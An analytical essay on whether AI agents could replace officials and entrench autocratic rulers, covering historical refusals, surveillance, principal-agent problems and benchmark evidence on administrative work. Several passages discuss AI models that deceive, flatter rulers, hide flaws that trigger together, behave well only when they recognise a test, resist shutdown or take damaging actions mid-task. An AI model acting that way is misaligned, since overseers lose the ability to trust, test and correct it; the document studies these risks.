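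On the night of 9 November 1989, crowds gathered at the Berlin Wall after an East German spokesman mistakenly announced that people could cross at once. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of passport control at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, repeatedly phoned his superiors but got no useful answer. He eventually opened the barrier on his own authority, and other crossings opened soon after. The regime was already in deep trouble, but Jäger's decision was a large part of why the border opened that night and without bloodshed.

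On 5 October 2000, hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade, Serbia, to demand that Slobodan Milošević accept his election defeat. Most of the police did not use the force he needed. The night before, the commander of a special police unit had met an opposition leader, Zoran Đinđić, and agreed that his men would not intervene. Milošević conceded on 6 October. The commander's agreement with Đinđić closely resembled the bargain between the enemy and the vizier in Egorov and Sonin's game.

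Other refusals have failed to stop an order from being carried out. In July 1942 a German police battalion received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. The historian Christopher Browning recounts in *Ordinary Men* that the commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of some 500 stepped forward. Others dropped out once the shooting had started, but the battalion still murdered about 1,500 people that day.

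Four cases cannot show how often refusal works, especially since people remember the successes better. The cases also leave out orders that rulers never gave because they expected a refusal, and expected refusals may restrain rulers more than actual ones. But the cases do suggest that refusal is more effective when the people refusing are hard to replace or bypass. Nixon could not easily get around Walters and Shultz, nobody could replace Jäger within the hour, and in Belgrade too many policemen held back at once. At Józefów, the commander had hundreds of other men to use in place of those who refused.

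Suppose five officials each have the same chance of refusing an order and decide independently. The order may need all five, as when a file passes from desk to desk, or only one of them. The last column shows the case where the order needs all five, but four have been replaced by AI that always obeys.

| Chance that each official refuses | Order succeeds if all five must comply | Order succeeds if any one is enough | Order succeeds if AI replaces four of the five |
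|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 99.999% | 90% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% | 50% |

AI would help the ruler most where an order has to pass through many reluctant officials, and very little where he can already choose among many willing people. The final column also shows that one remaining official can still block an order half the time if he is reluctant enough. Real officials do not decide independently. In Belgrade, each policeman who stood aside made it safer for the next one to do the same. Copies of one AI model would not need to watch each other in this way.

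Rulers recruited more willing enforcers long before AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, mentions that Bahrain staffs its police mostly with Pakistanis and keeps Shia citizens out of its security services. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Foreign police are less likely to have relatives among the protesters. AI agents would extend the use of outsiders to jobs that foreigners cannot easily do, such as reading tax files in the local language.

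A ruler may also be able to stop officials from resisting without replacing them. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they do or want. Governments are now collecting more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems. This would let a leader identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Slow work and leaks would become harder first, since they depend on concealment. An open refusal like Jäger's does not, though an official who expects to lose his post for it may be less willing to refuse. If Nagawa is right, officials' ability to check a ruler could weaken well before AI is good enough to do their jobs.

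### The last mile

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, presents the strongest objection to the entrenchment argument. Lian argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still need people to punish the offenses it detects by force, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian compares this step to the last mile in logistics, the final and often most expensive stage of a delivery.

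He also expects autocrats' costs to rise in unexpected ways. Better detection could raise them. Suppose a police force can make 1,000 home visits a week, and new cameras increase the number of offenders it identifies from 500 to 10,000. The government must either hire many more police officers, whom it has to pay and watch, or leave 9,000 people alone. If it leaves them alone, they learn that they can be caught on camera without being punished.

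Iran provides some evidence for his view. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) report in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that women continued to defy the rules, and that millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The regime clearly still needed armed men despite the cameras, but enough of them obeyed that the case does not show that this dependence put it in danger.

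Automatic sanctions could reduce a ruler's reliance on police and other officials to enforce orders in person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's health code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a change of color could stop someone from traveling or entering public places. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest. Staff who checked codes at a station would have turned these depositors away like anyone else with a red code, without necessarily knowing that they were helping to suppress a protest. Staff who did not know this would have been less likely to refuse.

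Governments could use the same approach with fines, benefits, licenses and bank accounts. It works best on people who have something the state can switch off and are acting alone or in small groups. It worked less well on crowds in November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that a surveillance system tuned to identify individuals struggled to contain the protests. On 7 December, the government announced that it was relaxing many of the rules. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters afterward, which suggests that a regime can give way to a crowd and then deal with the people in it one at a time.

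Surveillance may also prevent the confrontation from happening. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), the economist Martin Beraja suggests that autocracies could come to look less violent because they will have better technology for deterring unrest. The same article cites research in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* suggesting that fewer people protest once public security agencies have acquired such technology. If that effect is large, a ruler will need his police less often, but he will still need them when surveillance fails to prevent unrest, as Iran's cameras failed to in January 2026.

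Tokson argues in Lawfare that a largely automated police force would need far fewer people than a traditional one, so a commander would have fewer officers to win over before he could control a city or a country. If automation cut a force from 1,000 officers to 100, the ruler could pay each officer ten times as much from the same payroll and choose them more carefully. But his enemy would have only 100 officers to bribe, and each of them would control more of the force.

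Robots that could make arrests would remove the need for most of the remaining officers. Tokson says semi-autonomous police robots are at an early stage but expects them to become cheaper and more effective. Until they do, Lian's objection is strong for arrests and crowd control. It is much weaker for permits, taxes and benefits, where a decision can take effect in a database without an official meeting the person it harms.

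Officials can also resist the technology before it is in place. Gunitsky describes a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Those officials stood to lose bribes and perhaps their freedom, and a system that replaced them would also threaten their salaries. A ruler who wants to replace his officials with AI will need many of them to hand over their files, explain how they decide cases and correct the software's early mistakes.

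## The argument that the agency problem returns as an alignment problem

Skeptics of the entrenchment argument conclude that even if the officials hand over their files and the new system works, the ruler has only swapped one principal-agent problem for another. Kolt quotes an early version of this worry from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot interfere with a fast machine need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

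A human official poses five problems for a ruler. The official knows things the ruler doesn't, acts out of the ruler's sight, follows instructions that cannot cover everything, expects rewards, and may behave only as long as he fears punishment. AI reduces some of these problems and worsens others.

### What the ruler cannot see

An inspector knows better than the ministry whether he is honest and whether he understands chemical plants. Economists call this hidden information. They use the term hidden action for what he does when nobody is looking.

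Hidden information remains a problem with AI agents. Kolt points out that users may not know what an agent can do until they try it, particularly in a new setting, and may be unable to judge afterward whether it did a complex job well. How to find out what a model knows, and whether it reports this accurately, is still an open scientific question. People have had only a few years to learn the signs of dishonesty in AI agents, far less time than they have had to learn the signs in officials, such as a house too expensive for an official's salary.

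Hidden action is easier to deal with, because an AI agent can automatically record what it does, and developers can read the intermediate reasoning it writes out while planning. But somebody has to review the records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents in 10,000 offices each handle 20 cases a day and take 50 steps per case. That makes 10 million steps a day. If one reviewer can check 2,000 steps a day, the ministry needs 5,000 reviewers. It would more likely check a sample or have a second AI system read the records. Kolt warns that the second system could fail in the same ways as the first, and that its failures would do more damage if people had come to trust it.

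A complete record can also mislead. The entry "Sensor 4 below the limit, no violation" may be true even if sensor 4 is the only one upwind of the chimney. A reviewer would have to know the factory to notice this, and the ministry used to get that kind of knowledge from its inspector.

### What the instructions leave out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what each side should do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). A developer trains an AI system with a reward, a score for its behavior, and this score leaves things out just as a contract does. A worker told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in his path even if nobody mentioned it, because he fills the gap in his instructions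 from custom, law and common sense. A robot that scores points only for delivered boxes gets no points for avoiding the vase. The paper therefore proposes research on systems that can fill such gaps from the norms of the surrounding society, as people do.

Their paper is older than today's AI agents, whose language models have learned a great deal about ordinary customs from their training text. Few of these agents would need a warning about the vase. The gaps in political instructions are harder to fill. Suppose a ruler tells his inspection system to reduce smoke and protect tax revenue, but forgets to mention jobs. The system might close hundreds of small workshops in one poor county because they pollute heavily and pay little tax. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that an AI system often pushes whatever its designers forgot to mention to an extreme. A human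 inspector would probably have called the county's party secretary before closing so many workshops.

An AI agent will not take bribes as a human inspector might, but it may act in ways the ruler does not expect when its instructions do not cover a situation.

One remedy is to train agents to be uncertain about what their principal wants, so that they ask before acting. This would reduce mistakes, but somebody would have to answer their questions. If the agents in the 10,000 offices asked about 1 percent of their 200,000 daily cases, 100 officials would each have to answer 20 questions a day. Those officials would have discretion over the most sensitive cases in the country, and the ruler would have to worry about their honesty.

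### Rewards, punishment and fear

Higher pay is one way to keep an inspector from cheating, but Kolt argues that it would not work on AI agents, because they do not care about money by default. Developers could train an agent to value its own wealth, but this would create the conflict of interest that higher pay was meant to overcome. An agent trained to value its freedom might resist being switched off.

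Rewards may also address the wrong problem. Kolt writes that human agents mostly do harm because of bad motives, whereas AI agents often do harm because they are not competent at the task. A bonus that can make a corrupt inspector honest cannot help an AI agent that misreads a type of furnace it has never encountered.

Punishing an AI agent is similarly difficult. A principal can dismiss a human agent, have him fined or jailed, or ruin his reputation. Only dismissal has a close equivalent for software, and it is disruptive if the ministry depends on the system.

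Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that this would hurt authoritarian states in particular. They have long experience of controlling people with threats, but they cannot put an AI agent on trial, imprison it or frighten it into confessing. They also rely on loyalty, sacrifice and commitment to the party, which an AI agent can only simulate. Veitch therefore expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He adds that agents could copy themselves or move across borders, out of a security agency's reach.

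Veitch argues this but does not test it. Democracies cannot jail software either, so his claim that autocracies are especially exposed depends on how much more they rely on fear. They probably rely on it more, and they have fewer independent courts and newspapers to reveal that a system has gone wrong. But fear is useful only against an agent with something to gain by disobeying. A ruler has no need to frighten a well-aligned system, and he can have a badly aligned one retrained or deleted, provided he finds out in time. Simulated loyalty would also be good enough for him if it held up in a crisis, since he could never be certain of his bodyguards' feelings either.

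Veitch does not take into account that frightened officials hide bad news. A ruler who can punish everybody may therefore be the last to hear that a harvest has failed. An AI adviser, with no career or family to protect, might tell him the truth, though two other writers give reasons to doubt that it would.

### One ruler to deceive

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI system could take control of a dictatorship more easily than of a democracy. In a democracy it would have to influence a president, legislators, judges, newspapers and state governments. In a highly centralized state it might only have to manipulate one person. Harari compares such a ruler with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him.

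Tiberius had Sejanus executed in AD 31, and according to the ancient historian Josephus, he acted after his sister-in-law Antonia sent him a warning by a trusted slave. Sejanus controlled most, but not quite all, of the information that reached the emperor. A modern dictator also has generals, relatives and rivals who would notice if his orders became strange, and some would try to tell him. Harari's claim is therefore weak for a ruler who uses AI as one adviser among many, but it becomes stronger as AI replaces more of the people who could warn him.

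The claim also requires a system that is very good at reading and influencing people. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, concludes that an AI far more capable than any human institution might understand its principal much better than he understood it. Delegation is safe when the principal understands his agent well enough to judge its work, and that would reverse the relationship. Rost is writing about possible future systems, and today's AI agents do not have that advantage over a ruler and his staff.

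### The chancellor trap

A ruler could lose control without any AI system trying to take it from him. In *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to make the final decision, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. Chinese emperors had the right to decide everything, but none could read every report. Ministers and eunuchs who handled the paperwork could therefore acquire much of the emperor's power while he kept his throne. Niu describes three ways this happened and finds a counterpart to each in modern AI.

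The best-known case comes from the Qin dynasty. In 207 BC the chancellor Zhao Gao was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would oppose him. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted. Niu explains that the purpose was to show the whole court that honesty would be punished, which didn't require convincing anyone that the deer was a horse. The emperor could still give orders, but his officials were too frightened to tell him what was going on. Zhao Gao soon forced him to kill himself.

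Niu's modern counterpart to the story of Zhao Gao is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers. If the raters prefer confident, agreeable answers, the training will favor those answers even when they are wrong. A ruler who asks why his grain policy is succeeding may then get a fluent list of reasons even if it isn't succeeding. The parallel is loose, because Zhao Gao punished honesty in order to seize power, whereas sycophancy can arise without anyone plotting. It does suggest that a model may flatter a ruler even though it doesn't fear him. Niu predicts that a sycophantic model's answers will depend more on the wording of a question than on the facts. A ruler could check this by having one aide ask why the policy is working and another ask why it is failing.

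The Tang case concerns the order in which documents reach the ruler. After the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, Tang emperors found the regular bureaucracy too slow for military business and had palace eunuchs carry their messages instead. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to send some reports ahead and hold others back, which let them influence the emperor's decisions without forging anything. Niu writes that if news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign, it could not affect his decision.

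Many AI systems make a similar selection. In retrieval-augmented generation, software converts each document in a collection into a list of numbers, measures how close it is to the question, and passes the closest few to a language model, which writes its answer from them. A report that uses unfamiliar words may score badly and never reach the model, and the user sees no sign that it exists. If the ruler asks about "grain output", the software could leave out a county's report that people are eating bark, which may be the most important document in the archive.

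The first Ming emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 to keep power in his own hands, which left him with more paperwork than one man could manage. Later, grand secretaries read incoming documents for the emperor and attached a slip with a proposed reply. The emperor approved the reply in red ink or wrote another. Because approving a reply was much quicker than working through the matter himself, the secretaries' proposals usually became the decisions.

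Invented numbers can illustrate how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a ruler receives 200 drafts a day and needs one minute to approve a draft or 30 minutes to replace it. Approving them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. In a ten-hour day, he can replace at most 13 of them, or 6.5 percent, and approve the rest, however many are bad. An AI system that writes better prose than the secretaries do would make the bad drafts harder to spot. Niu's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which a lawyer filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked right, and checking it would have meant doing the research again.

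This matters for partial replacement. An official who signs each decision seems to remain in control, but if he has a minute per case, he may exercise very little judgment. He can still refuse to sign, but he may not notice when he should. The same is true of the ruler and the drafts he receives.

Niu chose the three dynasties because each isolates one mechanism, so they cannot show how often rulers fall into the trap. Other emperors got around their ministers. In the Qing dynasty, Kangxi and Yongzheng arranged for selected officials to send them sealed reports that bypassed the regular bureaucracy. A modern ruler could have two unrelated AI systems read the same archive, then compare what each left out. This is the old method of setting agencies against each other, and somebody would have to settle the disagreements.

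### A test with ten democracies

Niu also looks for signs of the trap in data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration absorbs problems before outsiders notice them, the public should hear about fewer AI failures as a government puts more of its services online.

To measure what the public hears, Niu uses the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures and controversies involving AI. The outcome is whether the database has any incident for a country in a given year. Niu measures digital administration by the country's score the year before on the United Nations' Online Service Index, which runs from 0 to 1. The model compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend.

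A rise of 0.1 on the online services index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that a country had any recorded incident. The number of incidents per person had no clear relationship with the index.

The result is fragile because it rests on 80 observations and is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, rather than the usual 5 percent. A second method reaches the 5 percent level, but it has to drop every country that had incidents in all years or in none, which leaves six countries and 48 observations. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and accepts that the data cannot be used to tell a government that hides its failures from one that has fewer of them.

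The test also fits the theory loosely. The database covers AI failures of every kind, including those of private companies, so many of the incidents have nothing to do with government offices. It records failures that became public, whereas the chancellor trap is about whether the ruler learns of them. An autocrat might want failures kept out of the newspapers but still reported to him. All ten countries are also democracies, with a free press that can report a failure once somebody discovers it. The data are compatible with Niu's argument but give little reason to believe that it holds in an autocracy.

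Niu also supports the argument with two scandals, the Robodebt scheme in Australia and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands. In both, a highly digitized government wrongly pursued large numbers of people for money long before the problem drew national attention. The scandals show that a record with few reported problems can conceal serious harm. A royal commission eventually investigated the Australian scheme, and a parliamentary inquiry examined the Dutch one. An autocrat who has weakened such bodies would have to discover the harm some other way.

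### When every office has the same flaw

Unlike human officials, copies of an AI model are all the same. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of defecting in a crisis. He can plan for about 100 defectors, and the number will almost certainly fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose he replaces them all with copies of one model that has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make it defect. The average is still 100, but there is a 99 percent chance that no copies defect and a 1 percent chance that all 10,000 do.

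He could use several models to spread the risk. The table assumes that each has its own 1 percent chance of a flaw and that the models divide the offices equally.

| Who runs the 10,000 offices | Average number that defect | Chance that none defect | Chance that at least half defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent officials | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten different models | 100 | 90% | About 1 in 41 million |
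| Two different models | 100 | 98% | 2% |
| One model | 100 | 99% | 1% |

With one model, the ruler would probably see no defections and could easily conclude that the danger had gone. Using two models doubles the chance of losing at least half the offices, though it makes losing all of them very unlikely. Ten models protect him much better, but only if their flaws are independent. Developers who use similar text and training methods may produce models with similar flaws, which would bring the risk closer to that of a single model.

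He also faces the 1 percent risk again each time he installs a new model that could have new flaws. If he installed one every year and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one flawed model in 20 years would be 18 percent.

The comparison overstates the difference, because human officials, like the police in Belgrade, do not defect independently either. But human plotters usually have to find and talk to one another, and any of those conversations may reach an informer. Copies of a flawed model could all fail in the same situation without communicating, so the secret police would have no conspiracy to uncover.

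The ruler's means of control can also fail together. Rost contrasts this with central banks, where one check can work when another fails. A bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders, and the government can replace them. Rost argues that with a vastly more capable AI, all these checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's work. A ministry that can still tell a good smoke report from a bad one has not reached that point, but dismissing the inspectors who know the difference could bring it closer.

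### Testing, copying and resetting

Defenders of AI officials can argue that the similarity of copies is also an advantage. If all copies behave alike, a ministry that tests one learns something about all 10,000, whereas it learns little about one human inspector by interviewing another. Suppose that testing catches nine out of ten flawed models, which is better than any loyalty test a ruler has ever had for his officials. A model that passes then has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being flawed, and the average number of defecting offices falls from 100 to ten.

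How much a trial helps depends on what triggers the flaw. If the flaw appears in one case out of 1,000, a trial with 5,000 ordinary cases will reveal it more than 99 percent of the time. But a trial that uses only factory permits, however many, will miss a flaw that appears only when the ruler is about to lose power. The ministry could simulate a coup, but a real one might look different. A model that obeyed in the simulation also might not obey in a real crisis. It might recognize the test and do what the ministry wanted, as several of Zhao Gao's officials did when they called a deer a horse, and researchers have already found AI systems that deceive people.

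AI agents have some clear advantages over human officials. They have no relatives to hire and no classmates in the provincial government, so a ruler has no need to rotate them. His engineers can also examine a model's internal workings, which they cannot do with a person, and replay what it did with a particular file. Niu proposes that systems also record which documents they found but left out, with a reason for each omission, so that a reviewer could spot a pattern. That would help with the problem of the Tang eunuchs.

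Inspecting a model has limits as well. Rost notes that current methods can pick out individual features inside a large model but do not fully explain its decisions. Kolt cites research showing that the reasoning a model writes out may not be the real basis for its answer. An engineer who relies on that reasoning may be misled, just as a minister may be misled by an official's excuse.

The analogy with human agents fails here because developers partly form an AI agent's dispositions when they train it. In economic models, the agent already has his own interests, and the principal has to bargain with him or threaten him. A well-trained AI agent obeys the ruler without needing a reason to, as no human official would, but the ruler cannot correct a badly trained one with a raise or a threat. His most important negotiation may therefore be with the vendor that trained the system.

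The last advantage of AI agents, in principle a large one, is that a government can reset them. A purge of disloyal officials takes months and gives the guilty time to act, whereas a ministry could replace a faulty model in every office overnight. This works only if somebody notices the fault and the system does not obstruct the change. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown, and Rost notes that nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system capable enough to resist.

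Even a perfectly corrigible system would be hard to switch off if nothing could take its place. Ten thousand offices would stop issuing permits, collecting taxes and paying benefits until the ministry had a replacement it trusted. The ruler could keep several thousand inspectors and clerks in reserve, but he would have to pay, train and monitor them.

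## How much official work AI can do, according to capability tests

The number of inspectors and clerks a ruler would still need depends on how much of their work AI can do. The best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The leading benchmarks focus on software and private office work, so they only loosely match the work of a county office.

Administration means reading an application, checking it against other records, asking for whatever is missing, writing a decision and entering it in a database. Inspection means choosing whom to check, searching accounts, visiting the site and recognizing a violation. Enforcement means applying the law, setting a penalty, issuing the order and making somebody comply.

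### Permits, benefits and other paperwork

Much of this work is producing documents from other documents. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested that skill using tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. Other experts compared a human's finished work with an AI model's, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

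The strongest models performed nearly as well as humans in the government sector, which includes compliance officers, social workers and administrative managers. But the scored set has only five tasks per occupation, so the government result is based on 25 tasks.

Newer models are probably better. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranks models on these tasks with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890 points, 121 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus would win about two out of three comparisons with GPT-5.5, by the standard Elo formula. The ratings compare models with each other, so they do not measure how often either model would beat a civil servant.

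GDPval also leaves out much of a clerk's work. Its tasks exclude personal data, proprietary software, conversations with other people and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. Each task also comes with full instructions, which applicants at a permit office seldom supply. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

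The same study helps estimate how much labor partial replacement would save. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, while GPT-5 took under five minutes to produce one. Suppose the professional reviews each attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's work is not better than his own. GPT-5's work was better 39 percent of the time, so the expected time per task is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11 percent. If every attempt were good enough, each task would still take about 113 minutes, so one official could do the work of three or four. A ruler who wanted to cut his staff by nine-tenths would have to let most decisions take effect with a much quicker review or none.

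A clerk also has to use several pieces of software, often old ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tests this with 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, which resembles a benefit claim, the AI agent has to file for travel expenses through an outdated website, following a policy document and matching receipts to bank records. It must also find an employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the case partway through, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user.

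In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. Its average score was 54.8 percent with credit for completed parts. The difference matters in a government office because an applicant gets nothing if an agent calculates a benefit correctly but pays it into the wrong account. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

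According to XLANG Lab, the agents could generally operate the programs. They failed because they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from and fixing mistakes.

Scores have risen since June. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a partial score of 72.6 percent for Astra and 70.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. These figures are not directly comparable with those from June, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. It also gave only the partial score, not the number of tasks Astra finished. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at asking questions when the answer could change the result, which would address one of the weaknesses XLANG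 Lab found.

Two broader tests gave similar results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, in which agents use real software and graders compare the resulting files with hidden answers. Astra scored 59.3 percent. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of AutomationBench in the same month and got 69 percent. The 28-point gap between two results for the same model is a reason not to treat any of these scores as the share of a clerk's job that AI can do.

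### Audits and site visits

An audit of a company's accounts may take days, and each discovery affects where the auditor looks next. The best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people do a set of software tasks so that METR can estimate how long each takes a human. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to show how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

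Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it tests too few long tasks. The same model's horizon falls to about four hours if it has to succeed 80 percent of the time, according to the version of METR's chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

A tax ministry would be unlikely to accept an auditor who got one case in five wrong. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 50 percent success on 16-hour tasks and 80 percent on four-hour tasks, would reach 99 percent on tasks of about ten minutes.

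That figure is only a rough illustration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Ten minutes falls within the flat range, where METR's simple curve fits badly, so the true 99 percent horizon could be quite different.

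The horizons also come from a narrow range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. When METR (2026) added more tasks in January, most of the new estimates stayed within the old margins of error, but the added tasks were similar to the existing ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used weaker data to look at other fields, including self-driving cars and computer use, and found rapid growth there too, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon of hours in programming might correspond to minutes in tax auditing.

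Data from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is harder for AI than METR's benchmark. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for impossible requests and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from METR's benchmark for current models are 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the gap is because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it might be as much as ten times faster. The messiness of real work, which is very common in government offices, would then account for the remaining factor of three or four.

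Agents are nevertheless improving quickly on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Of these two tasks, monitoring is closer to an inspector's job of watching a factory's sensor readings, although the factory's managers may have reason to hide problems from the inspector.

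An auditor also has to decide which oddities in the accounts are worth pursuing, and that judgment can't be checked automatically. METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, in work published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are very different from tax work, but they suggest that AI is weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically.

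None of these benchmarks tests in-person factory inspections. Some parts of a site visit are easy to automate. A fixed sensor can measure smoke without any AI, and a drone can photograph a chimney. Rozenshtein says the best facial recognition is more than 99.9 percent accurate, but this is a claim in a lecture, and accuracy on good photographs may not carry over to images from a dirty camera in the rain. An inspector also opens cupboards, questions the night shift and notices when filters look suspiciously new. To do this, a robot would need to move around an unfamiliar building, and the building's owner would need to cooperate or be forced to.

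### Legal decisions and penalties

Researchers in China have tested software on legal judgment for years. One test, CAIL2018, uses more than 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases. The program reads a description of the facts in each case and predicts the charge, the relevant articles of law and the prison sentence. The descriptions come from finished judgments, so a judge has already decided which witnesses to believe and which facts matter. A good result therefore shows that a program can match settled facts to the law and to past sentences, but not that it could establish the facts.

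In the factory case, if the file states that smoke exceeded the limit by 40 percent for six hours, a language model can probably find the right rule and work out the fine. But the owner is more likely to dispute the reading than the rule. He may say that the sensor was faulty, that the smoke came from next door or that an official had given him permission by telephone. To check these claims, somebody has to collect evidence that may not yet exist.

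Commercial praise for the newest models is weak evidence of how much official work they can do. OpenAI quotes a research head at Harvey as saying that Astra separates documents from established facts and exposes unfounded assumptions. Enforcement officials need those skills, but Harvey sells AI to lawyers, and the testimonial doesn't include an error rate.

Once somebody has set the penalty, issuing it is computer work like the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. An agent that can file an expense claim can probably issue a fine, but its mistakes may do more harm because it is taking money from people. XLANG Lab found that agents sometimes caused damage while completing a task. One published a project's code and exposed a secret access key with it. Another noticed that a computer had little disk space left, then filled it with audio files. A fining agent could similarly debit the right amount from an account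 that a factory needs to pay wages the next morning.

### Small errors over many cases

A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long case. Suppose a permit takes 20 steps, any mistake spoils the decision, and mistakes are independent and go uncorrected. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 82 percent of cases without error (0.99²⁰). The table applies this calculation to a district with 100,000 cases a year.

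| Accuracy at each step | Cases without error | Faulty cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 18,200 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 200 |

Checking the work helps as much as using a better model. If a second system with different weaknesses caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes at the accuracy in the first row, the district would move to the second row.

Human officials make many errors too. In SNAP, the federal food aid program that American states administer, overpayments and underpayments came to 10.9 percent of benefits paid in the 2024 fiscal year. This figure includes mistakes by applicants and measures money rather than cases, so it is only a rough comparison. Even so, an agent that gets 99.9 percent of steps right might well do better than the clerks in such a program, while one that gets 99 percent right probably would not. Human standards also vary. In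 GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts judging the same pair of documents agreed only 71 percent of the time.

A ruler would also count bribed decisions as errors. If a careful but corrupt inspector falsifies one report in four, an AI agent that gets one in six wrong by mistake gives the ruler more accurate information. Citizens might still prefer the inspector because they can predict what he will do.

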